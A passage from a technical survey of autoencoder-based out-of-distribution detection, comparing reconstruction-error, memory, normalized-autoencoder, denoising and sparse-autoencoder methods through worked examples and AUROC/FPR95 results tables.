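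### Comparing features before and after reconstruction

*READ* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) uses an ordinary pixel autoencoder but measures its error in a classifier's features. It passes the original image and the reconstruction through the same classifier and computes the Mahalanobis distance between their features. It then adds the distance from the original's features to the nearest known class, which avoids the problem of using a single average for several classes.

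A complexity coefficient then halves the reconstruction term for images whose compressed size falls within the middle 90% of the known data, and leaves it unchanged for simpler or more complex images. An image of unusual complexity therefore gets a higher novelty score than it otherwise would, whether or not its subject is new.

The method needs class labels but no real outliers, although the researchers tune it on noise and artificially distorted images. They also make a small change to each input before scoring it, which tends to separate known from novel images further. The table shows how much each part contributes with CIFAR-10 as the known data, averaged over nine datasets of novel images.

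| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest class | 0.902 | 0.463 |
| Reconstruction term | 0.754 | 0.553 |
| Sum of the two | 0.908 | 0.376 |
| Sum with complexity coefficient | 0.923 | 0.333 |
| Sum with coefficient and changed inputs | **0.934** | **0.285** |

Adding the reconstruction term barely changes the AUROC but reduces FPR95 considerably, so it helps mainly near the threshold. In a second version with a retrained classifier, the reconstruction term alone had an AUROC of only 0.591, and adding it raised the combined score's AUROC from 0.972 to 0.975.

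Detection is weaker on images similar to the known ones than the averages suggest. The first version scored 0.983 on resized LSUN scenes but 0.792 on CIFAR-100, with an FPR95 of 0.765. Using only the classifier's highest probability gave 0.878 on CIFAR-100. Jiang and colleagues observe that an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructs images of similar complexity about as well as known ones, and that comparing features instead of pixels does not change this.

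They also removed a black border from the cropped TinyImageNet and LSUN images before testing. Zhou also took the cropped images from a public release, and if those images still had the border, it may have made them easier to flag.

### Comparing errors in two subspaces

The detectors above ask how well a model of known data reconstructs an input. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also ask how well a model of other data does. Their method, RecOE, learns one subspace for the features of known images and another for those of auxiliary outliers, which are images from outside the known classes that serve as stand-ins for novel data. The score is

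S(x) = E_aux(x) − E_in(x)

where each *E* is the squared distance from the features to one subspace. A low score indicates novelty. The subtraction can cancel out some of the difficulty of an image. A known image with errors of 0.5 and 0.8 gets the same score as an easier one with errors of 0.1 and 0.4.

Training fine-tunes the classifier along with the subspaces. It reduces each group's error in its own subspace, penalises errors below a set margin in the other, and discourages shared directions between the two subspaces. RecOE therefore needs class labels and a large set of outliers. Shen and colleagues first scale all features to length one, which removes the bias that Zhou found.

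With CIFAR-10 as the known data and TinyImageNet as the outliers, RecOE had an AUROC of 0.987 and an FPR95 of 0.044, compared with 0.975 and 0.138 for standard training with the same outliers.

| Variant | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary principal component analysis | 0.574 | 0.844 |
| Two learned subspaces, classifier unchanged | 0.882 | 0.468 |
| Known-data subspace only, classifier fine-tuned | 0.906 | 0.382 |
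| Two subspaces, classifier fine-tuned | **0.911** | **0.363** |

The contrast between the two subspaces contributes only 0.005 to the final AUROC. Learning the subspaces and adapting the features to them matter much more.

RecOE compares best with other methods on novel images close to ImageNet's classes, where READ is weak. Its AUROC on these images was 0.885, compared with 0.823 for the best of the four alternatives. On more distant images, its AUROC was 0.936, slightly below the 0.948 of a Mahalanobis method that uses no outliers.

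The choice of outliers matters too. In a harder test, Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as known data and 800 others as outliers. RecOE had a worse AUROC than standard training with outliers (0.808 against 0.858) but a better FPR95 (0.636 against 0.692). The second subspace describes only the outliers in the training set, so it does little to help detect novel images that resemble neither group.

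### What each measure can miss

| Measure | Responds to | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Large changes in brightness | Changes in texture at similar brightness |
| SSIM | Changes in local brightness, contrast and pattern | New subjects that the network reconstructs accurately |
| LPIPS | Changes in features learned from photographs | Small displacements, and details those features ignore |
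| Code distance | Unusual codes, even with zero error | Novel inputs with familiar codes |
| Error in reconstructed features | Unusual combinations of a classifier's features | Anything the classifier has learned to ignore |
| Contrast of two subspaces | Features closer to the outliers than to known data | Novel inputs unlike the chosen outliers |

Measuring the mismatch in features works better for semantic shift than for covariate shift. A classifier that works equally well by day and by night has learned to discard much of the information about lighting, so a detector that uses only its features may miss a lighting failure. A pixel measure would be more likely to detect the change, but it would also respond to harmless differences in detail.

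Using several measures can cover more of these cases, but adding them into one score can hide a strong signal. Suppose an input's error is four standard deviations above average and its code distance is two below average. The sum is 2, the same as for an input that is one standard deviation above average on both. Separate thresholds would catch the first input. If each threshold flags 2.5% of known inputs, the two together flag at most 5%. Each is stricter than a single threshold set at 5%, so the detector may miss inputs that are moderately unusual on both measures.

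## Training autoencoders not to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary training does not penalize an autoencoder for reconstructing unfamiliar inputs well, and if the network rebuilds such an input almost perfectly, a better measure of reconstruction error will not help detect it. Researchers have tried to prevent this by constructing codes only from stored examples, by finding unfamiliar inputs with low reconstruction error and raising that error, and by training networks to undo distortions.

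### Building the code from a memory

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, put a memory between the encoder and the decoder. The memory is a table of *N* vectors, m₁ to m_N, each as long as the code. Instead of the encoder's output *z*, the decoder receives a weighted average of stored vectors that resemble it:

ẑ = w₁m₁ + … + w_N m_N

To find the weights, the network computes the cosine similarity dᵢ between *z* and each stored vector, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A softmax function converts the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1:

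wᵢ = exp(dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(dⱼ)

This formula spreads the weight across all the stored vectors. No weight can be zero, and because the similarities range only from −1 to 1, no weight can be more than e² ≈ 7.4 times another. Gong and colleagues therefore set every weight at or below a threshold λ to zero and rescale the others to add up to 1. They recommend a λ between 1/N and 3/N, which is one to three times the average weight. For example, with four stored vectors and similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0 and −0.5, the weights are about 0.39, 0.35, 0.16 and 0.10. A threshold of 1/4 keeps only the first two, which become 0.52 and 0.48.

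Training adjusts the stored vectors together with the encoder and decoder, using a small penalty that favours putting most of the weight on a few of these vectors. The vectors stay fixed after training. When Gong and colleagues gave an image of a 9 to a network trained on 5s, it returned a 5 of similar shape, so the reconstruction error was large.

Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, ẑ always lies in the region that the stored vectors enclose, even when the input is far outside the known data. But that region includes gaps between classes, and a code halfway between vectors from two classes may decode to an image that belongs to neither. Removing small weights prevents complicated mixtures of many vectors but still allows mixtures of two. For example, a stored vector for a 4 and one for a 7 may be enough to reconstruct a 9. Zhang and colleagues prevented mixtures across classes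 by using a separate memory for each class, but this requires labels.

### What the memory gains and costs

The table gives Gong and colleagues' AUROC on two image datasets, with one known class at a time, and on three surveillance video datasets, where vehicles and fights count as anomalies among pedestrians. The last column shows results with both the threshold and the penalty.

| Test | No memory | Memory, all weights | Memory, few weights |
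|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.962 | 0.973 | **0.975** |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.571 | 0.606 | **0.609** |
| UCSD-Ped2 | 0.917 | 0.929 | **0.941** |
| CUHK Avenue | 0.810 | 0.821 | **0.833** |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.697 | 0.688 | **0.712** |

On the images, nearly all the improvement comes from the memory itself. On ShanghaiTech, which covers 13 scenes, the memory helps only when the weights are sparse. This fits the idea that mixtures of unrelated patterns can rebuild anomalies, although the differences are small. On UCSD-Ped2, an ordinary autoencoder with an L1 penalty on its code also scored 0.929, so about half of the improvement there does not require a memory.

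The image tests train on only one class, so they don't test the method's main weakness, which is that it can mix stored vectors from different classes. Yoon and colleagues wanted to test the memory on nine known digits but could not get the training code. They instead used a vector-quantized autoencoder, which also limits the decoder to a finite set of stored vectors. With each of the ten digits held out in turn, its AUROC averaged 0.736, compared with 0.677 for an ordinary autoencoder, but it was only 0.272 when the held-out digit was 1. This indirect evidence suggests that a limited set of stored vectors does not stop a network from assembling new digits out of known strokes.

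Yoon and colleagues point out that the restriction can also raise the error on known data, because the network generalizes less. An unusual but genuine 7 will cause a false alarm if no mixture of stored vectors comes close to it. The memory adds negligible running time, since Gong and colleagues' networks took about 0.026 seconds per video frame with or without it.

### Treating the error as an energy

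Yoon and colleagues' normalized autoencoder uses the reconstruction error to assign a probability density to every possible input:

p(x) = exp(−e(x)/T) / Ω

The constant Ω is the integral of exp(−e(x)/T) over all inputs, so the total probability is 1. Inputs with lower error have higher probability, and the temperature T controls how quickly the probability falls as the error rises. Physicists use the same formula with energy in place of error, which is why the model is called an "energy-based model".

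Since the total is fixed, the network cannot make everything probable. If it copied every input perfectly, known images would be no more probable than random noise. Training maximizes the probability of the known data, which means minimizing the average of

−log p(x) = e(x)/T + log Ω

Ordinary training has only the first term. The effect of the second follows from its gradient with respect to the network's weights:

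∇log Ω = (1/Ω) ∫ ∇exp(−e(x)/T) dx = −(1/T) ∫ p(x) ∇e(x) dx

The last integral is the average of ∇e over inputs drawn from the model's own distribution. The full gradient is therefore

(1/T) · (average of ∇e over known data − average of ∇e over model samples)

Each training update moves the weights against the gradient, which lowers the error on known data and raises it on inputs to which the model assigns high probability.

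Suppose only three inputs exist, A, B and C, and the known data are half A and half B. If all three have the same error, the model gives each a probability of 1/3. With T = 1, and if training could adjust each error separately, the gradient for each error would be the input's share of the known data minus its probability under the model. That is 1/6 for A and B and −1/3 for C, so training lowers the errors on A and B and raises the error on C. Once C's error is 5 higher than the others, its probability is about 0.3% and its gradient is close to zero. In ordinary training the gradients are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so C's error does not change.

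Training an autoencoder not to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs reduces the need for a narrow code. When the digit 9 was held out and codes had 16 to 128 numbers, the normalized autoencoder scored between 0.830 and 0.926 after a shortened training run, while the ordinary one scored between 0.506 and 0.614. But the ordinary autoencoder did better with codes of 2 to 8 numbers.

### Finding the inputs to penalize

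The second average requires samples from the model. Yoon and colleagues produce them by Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves an input towards lower error and adds some random noise. With T = 1, each step is

x ← x − λ∇e(x) + σ · noise

If σ² = 2λ and the steps are small, a long enough walk visits inputs in proportion to their probability under the model. But training needs new samples at every update, which leaves time for only a few dozen steps per sample, so the samples depend on where the walk starts.

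A walk that starts at a training image stays close to the known data and can miss a distant region of low reconstruction error. Continuing earlier walks can leave the samples bunched in a few regions. Yoon and colleagues instead search first for a code whose decoded image has a low error, then decode it and continue the walk in pixel space. This works because any input that the network reconstructs well must be close to an image the decoder can produce.

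On the held-out digits, this starting point gave an average AUROC of 0.955. The two other approaches gave 0.679 and 0.682, hardly better than the ordinary autoencoder's 0.677, so poor sampling can remove almost all the benefit. Other choices matter almost as much. In tests with the digit 9, the AUROC fell from 0.957 to 0.662 when the codes were not confined to the surface of a sphere. In another test, it was 0.945 after 50 passes of ordinary training first, but 0.552 without them.

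The samples also follow the formula only loosely. For MNIST, Yoon and colleagues set λ to 10 and the initial σ to 0.05, which gives a temperature of σ²/2λ = 0.000125 instead of 1. The walk therefore moves toward the inputs with the lowest errors. This helps find the worst failures quickly but weakens the link between the error and a true probability.

### Results on digits and photographs

The table gives the AUROC for the four digits that Yoon and colleagues identify as especially prone to outlier reconstruction. The denoising autoencoder learns to remove random noise from its input. The variational autoencoder's score is its reconstruction error.

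| Network | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | Average, all ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.131 | 0.661 | 0.542 | 0.537 | 0.677 |
| Denoising | 0.124 | 0.884 | 0.533 | 0.625 | 0.731 |
| Variational | 0.391 | 0.860 | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.839 |
| Normalized | **0.919** | **0.949** | **0.975** | **0.934** | **0.955** |

The normalized autoencoder also detects familiar parts in the wrong arrangement. After training on all ten digits, its AUROC was 0.999 on digits with one half blacked out and 0.992 on images that joined halves of different digits. The ordinary autoencoder scored 0.523 and 0.761.

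On photographs, results improve most for simple novel images, where ordinary autoencoders fail. The ImageNet pictures are reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

| Novel data | CIFAR-10 known, ordinary | CIFAR-10 known, normalized | ImageNet known, ordinary | ImageNet known, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant grey | 0.006 | **0.963** | 0.005 | **0.966** |
| FashionMNIST | 0.650 | **0.819** | 0.915 | **0.994** |
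| SVHN | 0.175 | **0.920** | 0.102 | **0.985** |
| CelebA | 0.655 | **0.887** | 0.325 | **0.949** |
| Noise | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Yoon and colleagues explain that the decoder can usually produce simple images, so the search finds them and training raises their errors. They chose the settings for these tests using MNIST digits as novel data. The digits are also simple images, so this choice may have favoured settings that detect simplicity.

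### Jets in both directions

The swap test on particle jets is a better check for this bias. Dillon and colleagues measured their network before and after the normalized phase of training.

| Known jets | Novel jets | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCD | Top | 0.875 | **0.91** | 1 in 68 | **1 in 80** |
| Top | QCD | 0.579 | **0.89** | 1 in 12 | **1 in 350** |

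The false alarm rates are for a threshold that catches 20% of the novel jets. If the curves do not cross, the ABC measure from the earlier swap tests rises from 0.45 to 0.80, above the 0.52 that Finke and colleagues reached with brightness remapping and a blurred error. Some QCD jets still had errors as low as typical top jets did, so the network had not fully separated the classes.

Sampling was again unreliable. When Dillon and colleagues trained on top jets, the sampler sometimes collapsed, with the error on its samples growing without limit and the sampled images degenerating. They stopped training when this happened and kept the version with stable errors and a loss closest to zero. Choosing a version this way requires no novel data, but it does not guarantee that the chosen version is the best detector.

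### Later versions of the normalized autoencoder

In *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, Yoon, Noh and colleagues (2023) keep the samples closer to the known data. They encode a training image with a separate autoencoder, add noise to the code and decode it, which changes the image's shape or colours instead of adding random specks. The search for low-error inputs then starts from this altered image. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the AUROC rose from 0.935 to 0.981 on house numbers but fell from 0.874 to 0.828 on faces. The AUROC on house numbers was 0.827 when the separate autoencoder used a 32-number code and 0.989 when it used a 128-number code, so the researchers combine several autoencoders. On CIFAR-100, whose images look much like the known ones, both methods scored only about 0.63.

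*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, from the CMS experiment, addresses another problem with the training objective. Its known data are jets from collisions that produce top quarks, each described by eight numbers, and its novel data are jets containing some invisible dark matter particles. An ordinary autoencoder's AUROC rose at first, then fell back to about 0.5 as the autoencoder learned to reconstruct both kinds of jet. Reducing its code from six numbers to as few as two made no difference.

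The normalized version's training loss is the average error on known data minus the average error on samples. This loss can keep falling if the error on samples grows without limit. The CMS researchers prevented that with a loss that is smallest when the two averages are equal, but the detector still began to deteriorate after about 4,000 passes through the data. The averages can be equal even when the samples do not resemble the known data. For example, if the known inputs are the numbers 1 and 3, the samples are 1 and 100, and the network reconstructs all of them perfectly, both averages are zero.

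The Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that one set of points must move to match the other, detects this difference. Here it is (0 + 97)/2 = 48.5. In the CMS tests it rose sharply when the detector began to deteriorate, so developers can use it to decide when to stop training, without needing any novel data. The researchers then used the distance as the training loss. Training became stable, the lowest distance coincided with the best detection, and the results matched or exceeded those of the earlier version. The new version also worked when the known and novel jets were swapped.

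Calculating the distance takes about 90% of the training time and can make training up to ten times slower. The distance also becomes harder to estimate as the inputs gain dimensions. With *n* samples in *d* dimensions, the estimation error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d). Each jet is described by eight numbers, so halving the error could take 2⁸ = 256 times as many samples, and images could require far more. The researchers suggest averaging distances along many one-dimensional projections instead, which avoids this problem, but they have not tested it here.

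Das, Ostertag-Henning and colleagues (2026), in *NAE, Statistically*, tested whether the reconstruction error of a normalized autoencoder measures probability. They trained the autoencoder on points from two bell-shaped clusters in a plane, where the true density is known. The learned and true log densities had a correlation of 0.979, even though the code had more dimensions than the input. The match was worse far from the clusters, where a detector has to make many of its decisions. A second version replaces the fixed weights in the decoder's last layer with probability distributions, so it also gives an uncertainty for each score. This uncertainty is greater where data are scarce.

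The true density of real jets is unknown, so Das and colleagues trained one network on QCD jets and another on top jets, then compared the difference between their scores with the output of a classifier trained on labelled jets of both kinds. The two approximately agreed, which supports the probabilistic interpretation. However, the comparison tests only the difference between the two densities, so an error common to both networks could go unnoticed.

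### Training on distorted inputs

A simpler approach is to make artificial anomalies from the known data. In *Learning Not to Reconstruct Anomalies* (2021), the network receives a distorted input with probability *p* and an ordinary one otherwise. The target is always the undistorted original *x*. If x̃ is the distorted version, the average loss is

(1 − p) · |x − g(f(x))|² + p · |x − g(f(x̃))|²

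After training, the detector compares the network's output with its input. If the network removes a distortion completely, the error is the full size of the distortion. Suppose the known inputs are again pairs of equal numbers from (1, 1) to (3, 3), and the distortion replaces one number with −1. The network can learn to turn (3, −1) into (3, 3), with a mean squared error of 8, twice that of the linear autoencoder in the earlier example. But no distorted input is near (100, 100), so training still doesn't prevent the network from reconstructing it.

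How well a denoising autoencoder detects unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on the distortion it learns to remove. Yoon and colleagues tested one trained to remove random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. This training raised the AUROC on the held-out digit 3 from 0.734 to 0.935 but lowered it on the 0 from 0.819 to 0.769. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the denoising autoencoder scored 0.175 on house numbers, the same as the ordinary autoencoder, and 0.001 on constant images. Neither kind of image is noisy, so a network that has learned to remove noise is likely to change them little.

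More realistic distortions can help if the developer knows what faults to expect, such as scratches on a metal part. They can also cause false alarms, because a network that learns to erase stray lines from a 7 may also erase the crossbar that some people write.

*Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies* (2024) replaces the hand-made distortion with a second network, which learns to add as much noise as the autoencoder can reconstruct, while the autoencoder learns to remove that noise. As in the normalized autoencoder, the training examples depend on what the autoencoder can currently reconstruct, but here each one is made by adding noise to a known input.

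*Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* uses no artificial anomalies. It passes features through a sigmoid before comparing them, which weakens the training signal from extreme values. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at zero but only about 0.007 at 5, so training does little to teach the network to reproduce features that far out. Unlike the normalized autoencoder, the method does not train the network to raise the error on any input.

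### Assumptions and costs

| Method | Assumption about novel inputs | Extra work in training | Extra work in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | No small mixture of stored codes can rebuild them | Learning the stored vectors | One lookup |
| Normalized autoencoder | The search reaches them, or inputs like them | Dozens of sampling steps per update | None |
| Distorted inputs | They resemble the chosen distortions | Making the distortions | None |

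The normalized autoencoder requires the fewest assumptions about what novel inputs look like, but it is the slowest and hardest to train. On MNIST, one pass through the training data took ten minutes on a single graphics processor, so the 50 passes that Yoon and colleagues used would take more than eight hours. Slow training may be acceptable for a detector that needs to be fast only in use, such as an LHC trigger. If the likely faults are well understood, training on distorted inputs takes much less computation.

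All three methods treat everything in the training set as familiar, so they can learn to reconstruct any anomalies it contains. The CMS researchers suggest repeatedly retraining on the examples with the lowest errors to filter these out, but leave this for future work. The filter would also tend to remove rare but legitimate examples, which could then cause false alarms.

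## Sparse autoencoders on the features of an image classifier

A trained classifier's features (its internal activations) already separate cat pictures from lorry pictures, which a dictionary of pixel patches has trouble doing. Two detectors from 2026 therefore use sparse autoencoders trained on these activations and leave the classifier unchanged. The atoms are directions in the classifier's feature space, and the autoencoder never receives the image. Researchers had mostly used sparse autoencoders to interpret language models, where a single autoencoder unit often corresponds to a recognizable concept.

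### How a top-k sparse autoencoder works

Suppose a layer of the classifier describes an image by a vector *x* of *n* numbers. A top-k sparse autoencoder processes it in three steps:

1. The encoder multiplies *x* by a matrix and adds a constant to each result. This gives *p* scores, one for each unit, where *p* is larger than *n*.
2. It keeps the *k* highest scores and sets all the others to zero. The result is the sparse code *h*.
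3. The decoder multiplies each active unit's atom by its score and adds up the results, plus a constant vector *b*:

x̂ = h₁d₁ + … + hₚdₚ + b

Training adjusts the atoms and the encoder together to minimize the squared error |x − x̂|². A unit outside the top *k* for a given input contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training does not adjust it for that input. A unit that never reaches the top *k* stays unused, or "dead". A common remedy is an extra loss that trains dead units to reconstruct the error the active units leave.

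The first two steps replace the solver of classical sparse coding with one matrix multiplication and a sort. This is much faster, but the *k* chosen units may not give the smallest possible error for that input.

Other sparse autoencoders have no fixed *k*. They set only negative scores to zero and add an L1 penalty to the training loss, so the number of active units varies by input. Suppose the encoder's scores are (5, 3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2) for a familiar input and (1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6) for a strange one. With *k* = 2, the codes are (5, 3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0.9, 0, 0, 0). Without the limit, all five units stay active for both inputs, although training with the penalty would tend to remove the weak ones from the familiar code.

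A fixed *k* makes codes easier to compare, but every input then has the same number of active units, so that number cannot be used to identify unusual inputs. A plain image may also get too many units and a crowded one too few.

### Comparing codes with class averages

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train one top-k model on each of several layers of a classifier. They then discard the decoders, encode all the training images and store the average code of every class at every layer. For a new image, the detector looks up the average code μ of the class that the classifier predicts and computes its cosine similarity to the image's code:

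s = (h · μ) / (|h| |μ|)

The final score is the average of *s* over the layers, and a low score indicates novelty. With four layers and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the detector stores 4,000 average codes.

The table compares its AUROC with that of the alternative with the highest average for each classifier. The classifiers are a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and processes them together, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network. ImageNet is the known data for both.

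| Novel data | ViT, sparse codes | ViT, Mahalanobis distance | ResNet-50, sparse codes | ResNet-50, ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | **0.726** | 0.713 | 0.643 | **0.652** |
| NINCO | **0.873** | 0.864 | 0.784 | **0.787** |
| iNaturalist | **0.964** | 0.960 | **0.920** | 0.884 |
| Textures | **0.953** | 0.893 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| OpenImage-O | **0.929** | 0.923 | 0.875 | **0.897** |
| MNIST | **0.986** | 0.938 | **0.998** | 0.992 |
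| FashionMNIST | **0.982** | 0.934 | **0.996** | 0.977 |
| Chest X-rays | **0.981** | 0.926 | 0.976 | **0.983** |
| Average | **0.924** | 0.894 | **0.896** | 0.893 |

On the ViT, the average FPR95 also fell from 0.352 to 0.264. But about seven-eighths of the AUROC lead comes from textures, digits, clothing and X-rays, which look little like ImageNet photographs. Flagging every picture without colour should catch most of the digits, clothing and X-rays. On the near sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, the AUROC lead is about 0.01, and the FPR95 on SSB-hard is still 0.838.

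On ResNet-50, the lead in AUROC nearly disappears, and ViM has the better FPR95, at 0.293 against 0.305. ViM combines the classifier's class scores with the reconstruction error of principal component analysis, which is the part of the feature vector outside the main subspace of the known data. A linear reconstruction error on the features, combined with class scores, therefore does about as well here as four sparse autoencoders. On SSB-hard, the classifier's highest class score before the softmax gives 0.725 by itself, far above the sparse codes' 0.643.

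### Which layers detect which shift

For every dataset, using several layers gave a higher AUROC than using the last one alone. Among single layers, the last was best for detecting NINCO, as one would expect of photographs that differ from ImageNet mainly in subject, while earlier layers were better for artificially corrupted ImageNet images. When Karmacharya and colleagues plotted the codes in two dimensions, different kinds of corruption formed separate clusters at the fourth and seventh layers. At the last layer, the corrupted images largely overlapped with clean ones, probably because the classifier had discarded much of the information about the corruption.

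The stage at which the classifier processes the unusual property seems to matter more than whether the label is new. Textures were easiest to detect early, although their subjects are unfamiliar, while paintings, cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet classes were easiest to detect at the last layer, although their subjects are familiar. The division between early and late layers therefore does not match the division between covariate and semantic shift.

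Some of the benefit of adding layers does not depend on sparse autoencoders. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest known examples gained even more from the extra layers than the sparse codes did, including when it used raw activations. However, it still performed worse overall, and it has to store and search a large set of examples.

The codes are also not very sparse. At the two later ViT layers, 384 of 2,048 units are active for each image, and detection kept improving as *k* rose to about 448. This suggests that sparsity itself contributes less to detection than the comparison with class averages over several layers.

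However, sparse units can help explain why an image was flagged as unfamiliar. Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 describe what was common to the images that most strongly activated each unit, then judge whether the descriptions of an image's most active units fitted that image. The descriptions fitted known images more often than novel ones, and the gap was larger in later layers. Because the same model wrote and judged the descriptions, an error in a description could affect both steps.

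### Comparing activation profiles

*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) applies a single sparse autoencoder to the ViT's final summary of the image, a vector of 768 numbers. The autoencoder has 7,680 units, of which 128 are active for each image, and took about 17 minutes to train on one graphics processor. The paper calls the average code of a class its class activation profile.

The detector takes the 15% of units with the highest averages in the predicted class's profile and ignores the rest. It divides the image's activations on these units by their sum, which gives shares P₁, P₂ and so on, and does the same with the profile to get Q₁, Q₂ and so on. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

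divergence = Σᵢ Pᵢ · log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

The divergence is zero if the shares are identical, and a higher value indicates novelty. For a class with three important units whose average activations are 6, 3 and 1, the table gives the divergence, calculated with natural logarithms, and the cosine similarity for comparison.

| Image | Activations | Shares | Divergence | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
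| Known | 5, 3, 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Novel, weaker and flatter | 2, 2, 2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | **0.24** | **0.85** |
| Novel, weaker only | 3, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

For the flat image, the divergence is ⅓ · [log(0.33/0.6) + log(0.33/0.3) + log(0.33/0.1)] ≈ 0.24. The last image has half the usual activation on every unit, but this doesn't change either score because neither depends on overall strength.

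Real codes match the profile less closely than this example suggests. The detector compares 1,152 units, of which at most 128 are active in any image, so most of the image's shares are zero. If the active units account for a fraction *q* of the class profile, the divergence is at least log(1/q). In the example, an image that activates only the first unit has a divergence of log(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51. The score therefore depends heavily on whether an image activates the units most typical of its predicted class.

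### The right units, but weaker

Oh and colleagues developed this score after studying how novel images activate the units. For example, the classifier labeled some plant photographs from iNaturalist "plant pot". These photographs clearly activated the plant-pot units, though less than images of plant pots did, and hardly activated the rosehip units. Across classes and datasets, novel images activated the units of their predicted class more weakly than known images did, and their activation was spread more evenly over those units.

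Part of this finding follows from the method. The classifier computes its class scores from the same vector that the sparse autoencoder encodes, so an image it labels "plant pot" must have some plant-pot features. The profiles also list units in order of their average activation on known images, which favours a sharp peak for known images and a flatter curve for any other group. The weaker activation is more informative, although the score discards the part of the weakening that is the same for all units.

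In *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, Shin and Kim report that the finding holds only for novel images far from the known classes. Novel images close to those classes activate the predicted class's units much as known images do. Known images of the same class also differ widely in the units they activate. Each image activates 32 of the sparse autoencoder's 6,144 units, and two images of the same class have an average overlap of only about 0.09, or roughly five shared units, where overlap is the number of shared units divided by the number that either image uses.

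To get a stable description, Shin and Kim use the subspace spanned by the atoms of each class's 16 most active units. They project the image's features onto the predicted class's subspace and measure the Mahalanobis distance there. This discards the part of the features outside the subspace, which a reconstruction error would measure. They then add the distance, at half weight, to another detector's score.

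The addition improved the average AUROC on near novel data for all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven classifiers. But the sparse autoencoder was not essential. Over the seven classifiers, one strong detector had an average AUROC of 0.778 on its own and 0.797 when combined with either the sparse autoencoder's subspaces or subspaces from a separate principal component analysis of each class. Principal component analysis did better on five of the seven classifiers, while the sparse autoencoder's worst result was closer to the best available.

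### Results of the profile method

The table gives averages over SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, with ImageNet as the known data and a ViT as the classifier. The relative distance subtracts an image's distance to the known data as a whole. The normalized version, MDS++, first scales every feature vector to length one.

| Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | AUROC, all five | FPR95, all five |
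|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.735 | 0.860 | 0.810 | 0.638 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.790 | 0.926 | 0.872 | 0.444 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.801 | 0.926 | 0.876 | 0.434 |
| Profile divergence | 0.790 | 0.928 | 0.873 | 0.410 |
| Normalized Mahalanobis distance | **0.813** | **0.936** | **0.887** | **0.395** |

Oh and colleagues report the best average FPR95 in their main comparison, which leaves out the normalized distance. The last row averages the normalized distance's results on each dataset, which they give in an appendix. The normalized distance needs no sparse autoencoder and beats the profile method on every average, although the profile method has the lower FPR95 on SSB-hard and Textures. It improves on the ordinary Mahalanobis distance by correcting for the length of the feature vector, much like Zhou's relative error.

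The settings may also have favoured the profile method, because Oh and colleagues chose the combination of *k* and number of units partly for its FPR95 on the test datasets, which was the lowest. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the method's average AUROC was 0.872, compared with 0.885 for ViM.

On the same five datasets, Karmacharya and colleagues' results average an AUROC of 0.889 and an FPR95 of 0.388. The comparison with the profile method is approximate because the two papers' results for identical baselines differ slightly. About half of the difference in AUROC comes from Textures, which is easiest to detect from early layers, while the profile method uses only the last layer.

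Karmacharya and colleagues found that cosine similarity was the best way to compare codes, but in Oh and colleagues' tests it had an AUROC of only 0.814, against 0.873 for the divergence. Oh and colleagues' codes are much sparser, so even two images of the same class may share few active units, which lowers their cosine similarity.

### Scoring the sparse autoencoder's own error

Both detectors learn their units by reconstruction, but they score an image by its code and don't use the reconstruction error. They can therefore flag an image whose features the decoder reconstructs perfectly, as long as its code is unusual. In the three-unit example, the activations (2, 2, 2) are unusual however accurately the decoder turns them back into features. An ordinary autoencoder, which is scored by reconstruction error, misses outliers that it reconstructs well.

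Less work has tested the error directly. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet features from three image models and measured the error on the five novel datasets in the table above. They treated a low error on those images as good generalization, whereas a detector needs the error to be high. Features from ResNet, which was trained only on ImageNet, were trivially easy to reconstruct. Features from DINOv2 and CLIP, which are more general, were harder to reconstruct at first. The size of the error depended strongly on the model that produced the features, so a threshold set for one model would not suit another.

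In language models, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the error with a measure of surprising units:

F(x) = |x − x̂|² / s + Σᵢ hᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here *s* is the median error on the training data and pᵢ is the share of training inputs that activate unit *i*. A unit active for 1% of inputs has a weight of log 99 ≈ 4.6, and one active for half of them has a weight of zero. The score needs no class labels. The researchers use only models with an L1 penalty, since a fixed *k* would prevent the number of active units from rising.

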